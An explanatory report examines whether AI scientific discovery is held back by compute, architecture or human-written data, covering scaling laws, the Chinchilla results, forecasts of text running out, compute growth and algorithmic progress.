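# Is AI Scientific Discovery Limited by Compute, Architecture or Human-Generated Data?

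## The question and its three answers

Scientific discovery by artificial intelligence means using AI systems to find results that are true, previously unknown, and considered valuable by specialists in the field. Single-purpose programs did this first. AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind trained to predict the shapes of proteins, earned its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Large language models are the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from much of what people have written and can answer questions in nearly every science, yet in their first few years they discovered almost nothing new. People mostly gave one of three explanations: the models had too little computing power, they had the wrong design, or they had already learned what human writing could teach.

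The best-known form of the question comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's August 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. Patel asked Amodei what he, as a scientist, made of models that had memorized nearly all human knowledge but hadn't found one new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and that this might point to a cure.

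Amodei accepted the premise. He said the models' skill wasn't high enough yet, but "That is going to change with the scaling", by which he meant bigger models with more data and computing power. He admitted that he had no real answer to why knowing so much hadn't already given the models an edge, which was the harder half of the question. He guessed that they were close to having an edge in biology, because discoveries there depend on knowing many things, whereas in physics one has to think and come up with a formula.

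### The replies, and the dispute over the premise

The economist Alex Tabarrok quipped in 2023 that the models had made discoveries and people just hadn't asked for them. He was less sure by February 2025, when his short Marginal Revolution post *Dwarkesh's Question* relayed Patel's report that nobody had come up with a good answer. The writer Noah Carl looked at the replies on Twitter. The most popular came from Eric Michaud, an MIT graduate student, who suspected that the algorithms behind higher thought may not help a model trained only to predict the next word of human text. Most people who replied accepted the question's premise.

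In April 2025, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, the blogger Scott Alexander told Patel that humans miss such connections too. "Happy", "hapless" and "perhaps" all go back to a root meaning luck, and hardly anyone notices until they read it in an etymological dictionary. Patel countered with the example of David Anthony, who saw that languages from India to Europe share their words for wheel, cart and horse, and inferred a common ancestral people about a decade before the genetic evidence came in. Alexander replied that Anthony had got there through years of thought and good hunches, and that remembering every fact is no substitute for knowing which ones to compare. The number of possible comparisons supports his point, since 100,000 facts form about five billion pairs, nearly all of them worthless.

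Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had worked at OpenAI, asked in the same conversation whether anyone had seriously tried. He wanted to know whether people had built software to make the models look for connections, made the models big enough, and trained them to do it. He emphasized training most, since learning to predict text gives little reward for noticing new connections, but he conceded that a training environment for scientific discovery would be very hard to build.

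Meanwhile, others were debating whether the premise was true. Cole Wyeth, an AI researcher, wrote on the forum LessWrong that language models had made "precisely zero" novel connections or insights in any area of science. Abram Demski, who works on AI safety, asked for counterexamples and offered a rumored one. A chemist stuck on a step in a synthesis reportedly got a causal explanation and a modified setup from a model, and the setup worked. He couldn't find the idea anywhere online. Another participant proposed FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model wrote millions of programs and an evolutionary search picked out the few that solved a problem in combinatorics. Google's "AI co-scientist" was more contentious. It generated five hypotheses about drug-resistant bacteria, one of which matched a laboratory's then-unpublished result, but a commenter found that the laboratory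 had published a related finding and fed it into the system.

Wyeth did say that a proof of any open conjecture would count, provided nobody had constructed the conjecture for the purpose. That commitment was useful because much of the disagreement was over the word "discovery". RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (June 2025) predicted that experts would keep disagreeing about which results are "useful" or "novel", and doubted that an indisputable case would come soon. It identified pure mathematics as the easiest place to look, because a computer can check a proof.

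The indisputable case came within a year, in mathematics. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a model had resolved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős, the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and on November 20 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The laboratory sciences have moved less. Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming*, a very optimistic blog post from October 2026, still describes the AI results in drug discovery and neighboring fields as "very minor, preliminary efforts". The biomedical researcher Marinka Zitnik (2026) points to a likely reason in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. Checking a candidate solution in mathematics costs almost nothing, while a biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.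 Amodei was right that the failure wouldn't last, but mathematics came before biology, the reverse of what he had guessed.

### How developers make a language model

Building a model starts with an architecture, which sets how many layers of simple computing units the network has and how the units connect. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, which are numbers called weights. Most leading models use the transformer, an architecture from 2017. Its attention mechanism lets the network draw on any earlier part of a text when it computes the next piece. Older recurrent networks lacked this, and Amodei told Patel that the gains from scaling one of them would have followed a different slope.

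Pretraining comes next. Developers collect and clean text from across the internet and cut it into tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. At each position the network gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the training algorithm nudges the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher one. The measure of error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of that token's probability. If the text so far is "two plus two equals" and the network gives "four" a probability of 0.5, the loss at that spot is ln 2, or about 0.69. At a probability of 0.9 it falls to about 0.11. To keep lowering the average loss over trillions of tokens, the network has to pick up arithmetic, facts, and a fair amount about people, because all of these help with prediction. Amodei's example was a story in which Mary leaves an object in a room and Chuck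 removes it without her seeing. To continue the story well, the model needs to represent where Mary believes the object is.

Pretraining accounts for most of the well-known expense of developing AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

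The result is a good imitator of text. In post-training, developers show the model examples of the behavior they want and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, is rewarded for good outputs, and becomes more likely to produce similar ones. The source of the reward matters a lot. It can come from people, who say which of two answers they prefer, or from a verifier, a procedure that decides whether an answer is right, such as a program that runs the model's code or checks its proofs in Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable mathematics. The economist Tom Cunningham (2026), in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, thinks the source of the reward is the main dividing line. In his view, models that learn from human judgment get as far as human experts and rarely beyond, while models that learn by having their outputs tested against the real world can extend what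 humans know.

Finally, people use the model, a stage called inference. The weights normally stay fixed. The model produces one token at a time, and each token takes some computation. Newer "reasoning" models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and agents work through many steps, using tools such as code and search. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during inference. Earlier improvements came largely from larger models, more data and more pretraining.

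### What people mean by compute, architecture and data

Each of the three words covers several things, and people who seem to disagree are often talking about different ones.

Compute can mean training compute, the arithmetic operations that go into fitting the model, or inference compute, which the finished model uses to work on a problem. In 2023 "scaling" meant increasing training compute. The benefit of more inference compute depends heavily on the task. Cunningham points out that one query is enough to learn what an expert would think about a problem, and ten more add little. An unsolved problem can justify using billions of tokens if the answer turns out to be widely useful.

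Critics often blame architecture for limits that come from the training method. Sean Goedecke's *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?* describes a common skeptical argument that models estimate the likeliest next token from their training data, so their structure only lets them recombine old ideas. Goedecke disagrees, since people also get new ideas by recombining what they have read and experienced. Even if the skeptics were right, they would be objecting to next-token prediction, and developers can train the same transformer on a different objective. Michaud's reply and Kokotajlo's point about training also concern the objective, as does an earlier passage in Amodei's interview. When Patel asked what he would blame if scaling stalled, Amodei listed a shortage of data, a shortage of compute and the wrong architecture. If none of those were the cause, he said, he would suspect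 the objective, because the loss might put too much weight on common, superficial features of text and too little on the rare tokens that matter for something like expert programming. He named reinforcement learning as the remedy.

Some proposals don't fit under compute, architecture or data alone. The essay *LLM Daydreaming* argues that language models have failed to make breakthroughs because their weights are frozen during use, so they can't learn from experience, and because they have no equivalent of the background thinking a human mind does at rest. It proposes a loop in which software draws two random concepts from memory, a generator looks for a non-obvious link between them, a critic scores the result, and good results go back into memory. The network itself could stay the same, but running it this way would take twenty times as much compute as ordinary use, by a rough upper estimate,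 and would produce new training data.

When people say that AI is running out of data, they usually mean usable text written by people. Experimental data, such as measured protein structures, is a separate supply that grows only as fast as people make new measurements. A third kind is self-generated data. A developer can have a model attempt a thousand problems, keep the attempts that pass a verifier, and train on those. Where answers are easy to verify, this turns compute into data, so a shortage of text there is partly a question of how much compute the developer can pay for. Without a verifier, the model's mistakes go into the training set too.

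### Complements and substitutes

In this report, an input is the limiting factor if increasing it by a given percentage, with the others fixed, would speed up discovery more than the same percentage increase in any other input. The limiting factor depends on how the inputs combine. Two cases with invented numbers show the range of possible answers.

Suppose a model proposes 1,000 candidate drugs a month and the laboratory can test 50. Doubling the computing power so that the model proposes 2,000 would still leave only 50 tested, while doubling the laboratory's capacity would raise the number to 100. Economists call such inputs complements, meaning that they have to rise together and the scarcest one limits output. If the laboratory grew enough to test all 1,000 candidates, the supply of proposals would become the limit, and expanding the laboratory further would do nothing.

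Now suppose the model proposes 1,000 proofs a month, one in 500 is right, and a proof checker checks them all at almost no cost. That yields 1,000 × 1/500 = 2 correct proofs. Twice as many attempts would yield 4, and so would a better model that is right once in 250. Here the inputs are substitutes, so a team that can't get better training data can buy more attempts instead. But if the model's chance of success is zero, no number of attempts will help. People who blame the architecture are, roughly, claiming that the chance is zero for important discoveries.

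If one drug candidate in 500 works, a laboratory that tests 50 a month finds a working one every ten months on average. Proposing more candidates won't shorten that, but a model that is right once in 250 would cut it to five months without any new equipment. A bottleneck in the laboratory therefore makes extra ideas useless without making better ideas less valuable.

People disagree about how far better ideas can replace experiments, and Cunningham thinks it varies by subject. In a domain with very many independent parts, he thinks nothing replaces collecting data. Thinking harder helps in a domain that looks complicated but follows a few regularities, and he notes that many domains that seemed to be of the first kind turned out to be of the second. The same disagreement appears in forecasts of AI systems that do AI research. In 2025 Patel doubted that a shortage of researchers was the main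 limit, because he had heard that laboratories that could hire far more people had only 20 to 30 on the core pretraining team. Kokotajlo accepted that extra copies of an AI researcher would soon add little, and expected the limits to become compute for experiments and "taste", meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run.

### What would count as evidence

The cleanest evidence that compute is the limit would be two models that differ only in compute, where the larger makes discoveries and the smaller doesn't. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most of the usable evidence is indirect: how prediction error falls as compute grows, how much past progress followed the growth in hardware, and whether the same model can solve problems with a billion tokens that it couldn't solve with a million. Kokotajlo conceded in April 2025 that moderately bigger models hadn't produced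 the missing connections so far, which counts a little against the view that training compute is the only limit.

To show that architecture is the limit, someone would need a different kind of network that, with equal data and compute, does something transformers can't do at any size. Discoveries by transformers are evidence against this limit, at least in the fields where they occur. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists two landmarks after the transformer, training on human feedback in 2022 and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024, and neither is a new architecture. If that list is about right, a new architecture isn't the difference between the models Patel asked about and the ones that solved famous problems. But companies keep their designs secret and may have changed them more than outsiders know.

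If human text is the limit, discovery should slow down as the supply of new text does, and should lag in fields where people have written little. Continued gains on a nearly constant stock of text would be evidence against this, as would gains from a model's own verified output. If experimental data is the limit, the same model should discover more when given new measurements. Goedecke considered the idea that models lacked new ideas because they couldn't run experiments, but rejected it because mathematics needs no laboratory and the models had produced nothing interesting there either. This was a good objection when he made it, but in 2026 models produced interesting results in mathematics before other fields, which supports the idea he rejected.

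That comparison is only between fields, which differ in many ways. In *How much has discovery accelerated?*, the evaluation group METR (2026) compared public records in August, before the autumn's proofs. Reported software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Solutions to listed mathematical problems had risen somewhat, and records in optimization, such as the speed of standard solvers, showed no clear change. Optimization records are easy to check, so ease of checking can't fully explain the differences. METR's possible explanations include heavier spending on the search for vulnerabilities, differences in how well the models suit each field, secrecy about improvements inside AI companies, and poor records. METR also cautions against reading too much into discoveries that began with a generic prompt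 from a non-expert, because much human expertise may have gone into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer.

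## Scaling laws and forecasts of when human text runs out

When Amodei told Patel in 2023 that scaling would solve the problem, he was drawing on a project he had guided at OpenAI three years earlier. The resulting paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), measured how a transformer's prediction error falls as the model grows. The error fell so regularly that developers could use a formula, called a scaling law, to predict roughly how low it would be in a larger model. Scaling laws were the best early evidence for the compute explanation, and they also gave rise to the worry about running out of text.

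### Two answers on how to spend a budget

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Each time they multiplied parameters, data or compute by a given factor while keeping the other inputs plentiful, the loss fell by the same percentage. Doubling the number of parameters cut it by about 5 percent. Ten times as much compute, allocated optimally, cut it by about 11 percent. At that rate, halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute.

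The network's shape hardly affected its loss. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a 48-layer one of about the same size. This is only weak evidence against architecture as the limit, since both networks were transformers.

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text, because the compute needed to train on each token grows in proportion to the model's size. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data", they wrote. Developers mostly followed the advice. GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG had 175, 280 and 530 billion parameters, but each was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

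The 2020 equations contained an early forecast of a data limit. The trends for compute and data contradicted each other when extended past about a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Kaplan and colleagues guessed that a model at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in human language. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, used about 500 times that much compute, so the guess was at best very early.

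In 2022 the advice changed. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers at DeepMind, with up to 16 billion parameters and up to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because the preceding words often don't determine the next one. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A, B, a and b are fitted constants.

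The best way to use a given amount of compute is to balance the two penalties. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated this balance in three ways and found each time that N and D should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make the model about 3.2 times larger (roughly the square root of 10) and train it on about 3.2 times as much text. The resulting rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two.

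Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to how Kaplan and colleagues scheduled the size of training steps. A training algorithm usually takes smaller and smaller steps toward the end of a run, and the loss drops as the steps shrink. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for every model and read off losses partway through, which made short runs look worse than they would have with their own schedules. This distorted the comparison between training on more text and using a larger model. The models Kaplan and colleagues trained were also mostly much smaller, many with under 100 million parameters.

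Hoffmann and colleagues tested this directly with a model named Chinchilla, which they trained with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). On MMLU, an exam with questions from 57 academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent, Gopher 60.0 and GPT-3 43.9. Because Chinchilla was smaller, it also took less compute to run.

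This is strong evidence that the models of 2020 and 2021 had too little text for their size, but weaker evidence for the exact ratio. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, and they saw signs that their formula overestimates the best size for very large models. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that rebuilt part of their data, disputes their confidence intervals. One ran from 0.454 to 0.455, which is implausibly narrow for a few hundred training runs. I would treat the figure of 20 as right to within a factor of about two.

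### Why more compute needs more text

The formula ties compute to text because of how a network learns. For each token, the network makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). The training algorithm then works backward through the network to adjust the weights, which takes about four more. Training compute is therefore about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

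C = 6ND

At 20 training tokens per parameter, compute determines both the best model size and the amount of text needed to train it. The text needed grows with the square root of compute, so a hundred times more compute requires ten times more text.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that 300 trillion tokens of usable human text exist. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 300 trillion ÷ 20 = 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take 6 × (1.5 × 10^13) × (3 × 10^14) = 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. The table compares this with smaller and larger budgets.

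| Training compute | Best model size | Text needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP (Chinchilla) | 70 billion parameters | 1.4 trillion tokens |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP (leading models of 2023) | 0.65 trillion | 13 trillion |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (largest known run) | 2 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP | 15 trillion | 300 trillion |
| 2.7 × 10^29 FLOP | 47 trillion | 950 trillion |

A developer with the budget in the last row would need three times as much text as exists. The extra compute could still go into a bigger model, but it would help less. Suppose that the size penalty and the text penalty each equal 1 unit when the text runs out, and that both exponents are one third, which is close to the fitted values. Using ten times the compute, all for a larger model, lowers the size penalty to 0.46 and the total from 2 to 1.46. With unlimited text, the same compute would have lowered the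 total to 1.36. The gap widens as compute grows, because even an infinitely large model keeps the whole text penalty of 1. Growing the model and the text equally would bring the total down to 1 with 8 times the parameters and 8 times the text, which takes 64 times the compute.

Epoch AI got a similar answer from a similar calculation with the published law. With the text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, making models bigger can improve them only about as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would have with enough text. So scaling would still bring some useful gains after the text supply ran out, but they would shrink. These calculations extrapolate the law far beyond Chinchilla, though. A model with 15 trillion parameters would be about 200 times as large and take about 46,000 times the compute to train.

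The rule also assumes that the developer wants the lowest loss for a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many developers instead want a small model that is cheap to run, so they deliberately train it on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which researchers call overtraining. Meta's Llama 3, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is over 200 per parameter for the 70-billion-parameter version and nearly 1,900 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Overtraining matters for discovery because a model that works on one problem for billions of tokens has to be cheap to run, and overtraining it to make it cheap uses up text faster.

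### How much text people have written

The standard estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they revised heavily in 2024. They estimated the supply of public human text, projected developers' demand for it, and estimated the year when demand would reach supply.

Villalobos and colleagues began with the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about 4 bytes, so the central estimates give roughly 440 trillion tokens. All three numbers are uncertain. Google's index, for example, could hold anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion pages. When the researchers repeatedly drew each number at random from its plausible range, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

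As a check, they estimated how much text internet users write and added it up over the years. The total was 3,100 trillion tokens, with an interval from 1,900 to 5,200 trillion. It includes private messages and closed platforms such as Facebook, so it's an upper bound on what a developer could collect from the open web.

Two adjustments turn the raw stock of 510 trillion tokens into an estimate of usable text. Much of the web is junk or duplication, and filtering experiments suggest that developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of it without hurting the model. But a model can benefit from reading the same text several times, which Villalobos and colleagues counted as multiplying the supply by 3 to 5. With middling values, 510 trillion × 0.2 × 4 gives about 400 trillion tokens, the figure in the paper. Epoch AI's summary rounds the stock to about 300 trillion, with a 90 percent interval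 from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Since 2010, the amount of text used to train notable language models had grown about 2.4-fold a year, while the web was growing by 0 to 10 percent a year. The largest datasets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. Growing 2.4-fold a year, they would reach the estimated supply of 300 trillion in just under four years, in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a second projection based on compute growth and the 20-token rule. The combined median was also 2028, with an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032. If developers overtrained their models fivefold, the date would come a year sooner. At a hundredfold, it would have been 2025.

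The first version of the forecast, in 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Two findings delayed that date by four years. Carefully filtered web text is at least as good for training as collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate of usable text about fivefold. Models also tolerate repeated training on the same text, which raised it another two to five times. The estimate grew because researchers learned to use existing text better, not because they found more, and they may well improve on this again.

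The total supply of text may overstate how much is left for science. The 2022 estimate of high-quality text was about 10 trillion tokens, about half from the web and half from curated sources such as books and published papers. If that was roughly right, the curated half came to only 5 trillion tokens, and the largest datasets of 2024 were already several times bigger. Most of the text that developers have yet to use is ordinary web pages, which contain little that a scientist would need. This suggests that the scientific literature stopped contributing to the growth of training data some years ago, well before the discoveries of 2026.

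### Checking the forecast

The forecast interval begins in 2026, and there is no public sign that text has run out. By Epoch AI's count, the largest known training run is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If xAI had followed the 20-token rule and spent all of this compute on pretraining, it would have needed about 41 trillion tokens, or a seventh of the estimated stock. Under the same rule, a run would need about 50 times as much compute to use the whole stock. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a fiftyfold increase would take about two and a half years, until early 2028, which is close to the original median forecast.

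This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations extend the same trend. Companies also keep their datasets secret and may have done larger runs that outsiders don't know about. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP no longer implies a matching amount of text, because reinforcement learning now takes a large share of compute and doesn't use up human text the way pretraining does.

Developers could pay people to write more, but Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Using private messages and closed platforms would delay the limit by only about a year and a half and would seriously breach privacy. Images and video contain too little data to help much. Villalobos and colleagues were more hopeful about model-generated text, which works best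 where a verifier can check it, and they expected that developers would probably find a way around the limit. In 2023, Amodei put the chance that a lack of data would stall scaling at 10 percent.

### Sutskever and the end of pretraining

In December 2024, at the AI conference NeurIPS, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, said that the limit had arrived. He argued that computing power keeps growing but data doesn't, "because we have but one internet", so pretraining in its current form will "unquestionably end" (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*). According to The Decoder, he used the phrase "peak data" and compared text to fossil fuel. He also mentioned ways forward, including models that generate new data and models that weigh several answers before choosing one.

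Epoch AI's estimates don't support the strong reading of Sutskever's claim. In late 2024 the largest known datasets were around a twentieth of the estimated stock of human text. But a model can run short of new knowledge long before it runs out of new tokens, since the ten-thousandth web page on a topic adds little to the first hundred. Sutskever may have had this limitation in mind, as The Decoder suggested. The scaling law can't settle whether new knowledge is running short, because it treats all tokens from the same mixture as equal.

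Sutskever extended the argument in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He divided AI's recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He said companies liked scaling because adding compute and data to a known recipe was sure to return something, whereas research might return nothing. But the scale had become so large that he didn't believe another hundredfold increase would transform everything. He expected a return to research, "just with big computers".

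Sutskever's deeper complaint was that models generalize much worse than people do. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model trains on and knows far less, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the model's mistakes. He compared a model to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while another student practices for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and has the better career. If he is right, the underlying limit is a training method that needs so much text, and the shortage of text is a result of that.

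Nobody has tested the claim about a hundredfold increase in pretraining, which would take nearly three years at fivefold growth a year. The proofs of 2026 came within a year of the interview, so such an increase can't have produced them. That fits his view that the recipe matters more than scale. It also shows that the recipes of the time were closer to discovery, at least in mathematics, than his remarks suggested.

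In July 2026, Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, made a deal with the chipmaker Nvidia for about ten times as much compute. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," he said, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). The company had released no notable models or papers by then, so outsiders can't tell what the research is. Still, the deal suggests that even a leading critic of scaling regards ideas and compute as complements.

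### How fast compute can grow

Text becomes the limit in 2028 only if compute keeps growing fast enough to use it up. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the growth would soon slow because investors won't spend a trillion dollars at once on an uncertain return. They pay for one expansion, wait to see what the resulting models earn, and decide on the next. As the projects get bigger, each round takes longer because the developer has to build what it used to rent.

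| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About half a year |
| About $3 billion | Build a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | About 2 years |
| About $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

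Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the delays move that to about 2035. The main objection is that companies can build faster. xAI finished Colossus, a data center with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, when a project of that size usually takes one to two years. Epoch AI accepted that the added delay might be nearer four months than eight or twelve, but thought some slowdown was very likely.

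Plans for the largest sites suggest the opposite. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected that by the end of 2026 xAI's Colossus 2 would more than double the existing record of just over 20 such runs a month, and that by the end of 2027 a Microsoft site in Wisconsin would pass 225. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the Wisconsin site could do the 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP run in around six months.

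Training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. If the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year while the world's supply of AI chips grows 2.5-fold, its developer has to make up a factor of two every year by taking a larger share of the world's chips, devoting more of its own chips to one run, or running them for longer. Developers have some room to take a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used under half. There is less room to lengthen runs, which has supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI thinks overall growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

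If the largest run also grew only 2.5-fold a year from Grok 4 onward, developers would reach the 2.7 × 10^28 mark near the end of 2029 instead of early 2028. A shortage of compute would delay the shortage of text. Developers could plausibly reach both limits in the late 2020s, but the trends are too uncertain to say which will come first.

### Prediction error and discovery

All of this concerns the loss, and Amodei's worry that the loss gives too little weight to rare but important tokens applies especially to discoveries. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the decisive step in a new idea, and a better model raises the probability of that token from 0.001 to 0.1. The loss on that token falls from 6.9 to 2.3, but the average loss falls by less than 0.00005, which is too little for any scaling experiment to detect.

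Kaplan and colleagues raised this problem in 2020, writing that researchers would need to check whether a lower loss makes models better at tasks people care about. They warned that a smooth curve can hide sudden changes in ability, just as steady economic growth doesn't show which inventions are behind it. Long chains of reasoning show how this can happen. If a proof takes 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99 percent of the time, it completes about one proof in 23,000. At 99.5 percent, it completes about one in 150. That 150-fold gain could determine whether a team that can easily check proofs gets a correct one.

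Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse on college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. It also did worse on four of another 62 tasks, two of which tested mathematical induction and logical arguments. These tests are short, and a few losses among more than a hundred comparisons could be chance. But the losses are mostly in the subjects where AI later made its greatest discoveries. Training on more text with the same compute improved knowledge of the world but did little for the kind of reasoning that proofs need.

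The training target also imposes a limit. The constant E is the loss of an ideal predictor of human writing, so a model that reached it would predict text as well as possible. Most writing about a discovery comes after someone has made it, so a model can predict nearly all of that text by remembering the result. Predicting the first paper without already knowing the result would take something closer to making the discovery. Pretraining rewards both kinds of prediction, but the second is rare. Villalobos and colleagues thought that models would probably have to learn from real-world experiments or other direct experience at some point to surpass human knowledge of the world.

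Finally, the laws relate pretraining inputs to pretraining loss, and leave out reinforcement learning, tools, and the tokens a finished model uses on a problem. In the 2025 interview, Patel said he knew of no relation for the newer methods as clean as the one for pretraining. Sutskever replied that companies were by then reportedly using more compute on reinforcement learning than on pretraining, and that he wouldn't even call this scaling. He would instead ask whether it was the most productive use of the compute.

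## How much past progress came from compute and how much from better methods

Scaling laws describe how models improve with more compute when methods stay the same, but developers kept changing their methods while they scaled. They replaced recurrent networks with transformers, trained models on more text relative to their size, and learned to filter that text. To compare the contributions of compute and methods, researchers measure each improvement in method by the compute it saves.

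### Better methods as saved compute

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given score, such as a certain loss on a standard text. Researchers estimate it by comparing models from different years. If a 2022 model matches a 2018 model with a tenth of the compute, methods improved tenfold in four years. Multiplying that gain by the growth in actual compute gives the growth in "effective compute".

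The standard study is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that had scores on Wikipedia text or on an older test collection, the Penn Treebank. It adjusts the Chinchilla formula so that each parameter and token counts for more the later a model appeared, by a factor that grows exponentially with time. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given score halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the fit implies a 22,000-fold gain from better methods, while actual compute grew about a million-fold.

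Gains from compute and from better methods multiply, so their shares are usually calculated with logarithms. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year. If methods improve threefold a year, which is about what an 8-month halving time in the compute needed for a given performance implies, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year. In base-10 logarithms that is 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18, so compute's share is 0.70 / 1.18, or 59 percent.

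Compute's share depends heavily on how fast methods improve. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 study, guesses that methods now improve about tenfold a year when post-training is included. That would cut compute's share to 41 percent. His 80 percent interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold, which would put the share between 70 and 29 percent.

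The interval is wide because few developers publish how much compute they use for training, so many estimates depend on a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the compute. Over a year, that rate would give a gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold. Estimates also depend on the score used for comparison. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that the compute needed to train image classifiers halved every 7.7 months at 60 percent accuracy and every 0.67 months at 88 percent.

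The 2024 fit also has a selection problem because it treats all developers as having equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the firms with the largest datasets also tend to have the best algorithms. His first-pass correction makes estimated progress about nine times slower, which would turn a halving time of 8 months into one of 6 years. Ho himself calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". More generally, methods and compute improved together, so the record of past models contains few cases where one changed and the other didn't.

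### Gains that appear only at scale

Experiments can separate the effects of compute and better methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) swapped out the components of a small transformer one at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of these components, such as the way the network tracks word order, saved less than a factor of two. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, the leading kind of recurrent network before 2017. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, saved a factor of 7.9, far below the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested raised the total to about 76, compared with a historical estimate of 22,000.

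The transformer's advantage over the LSTM appears to grow with compute. In experiments with models of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

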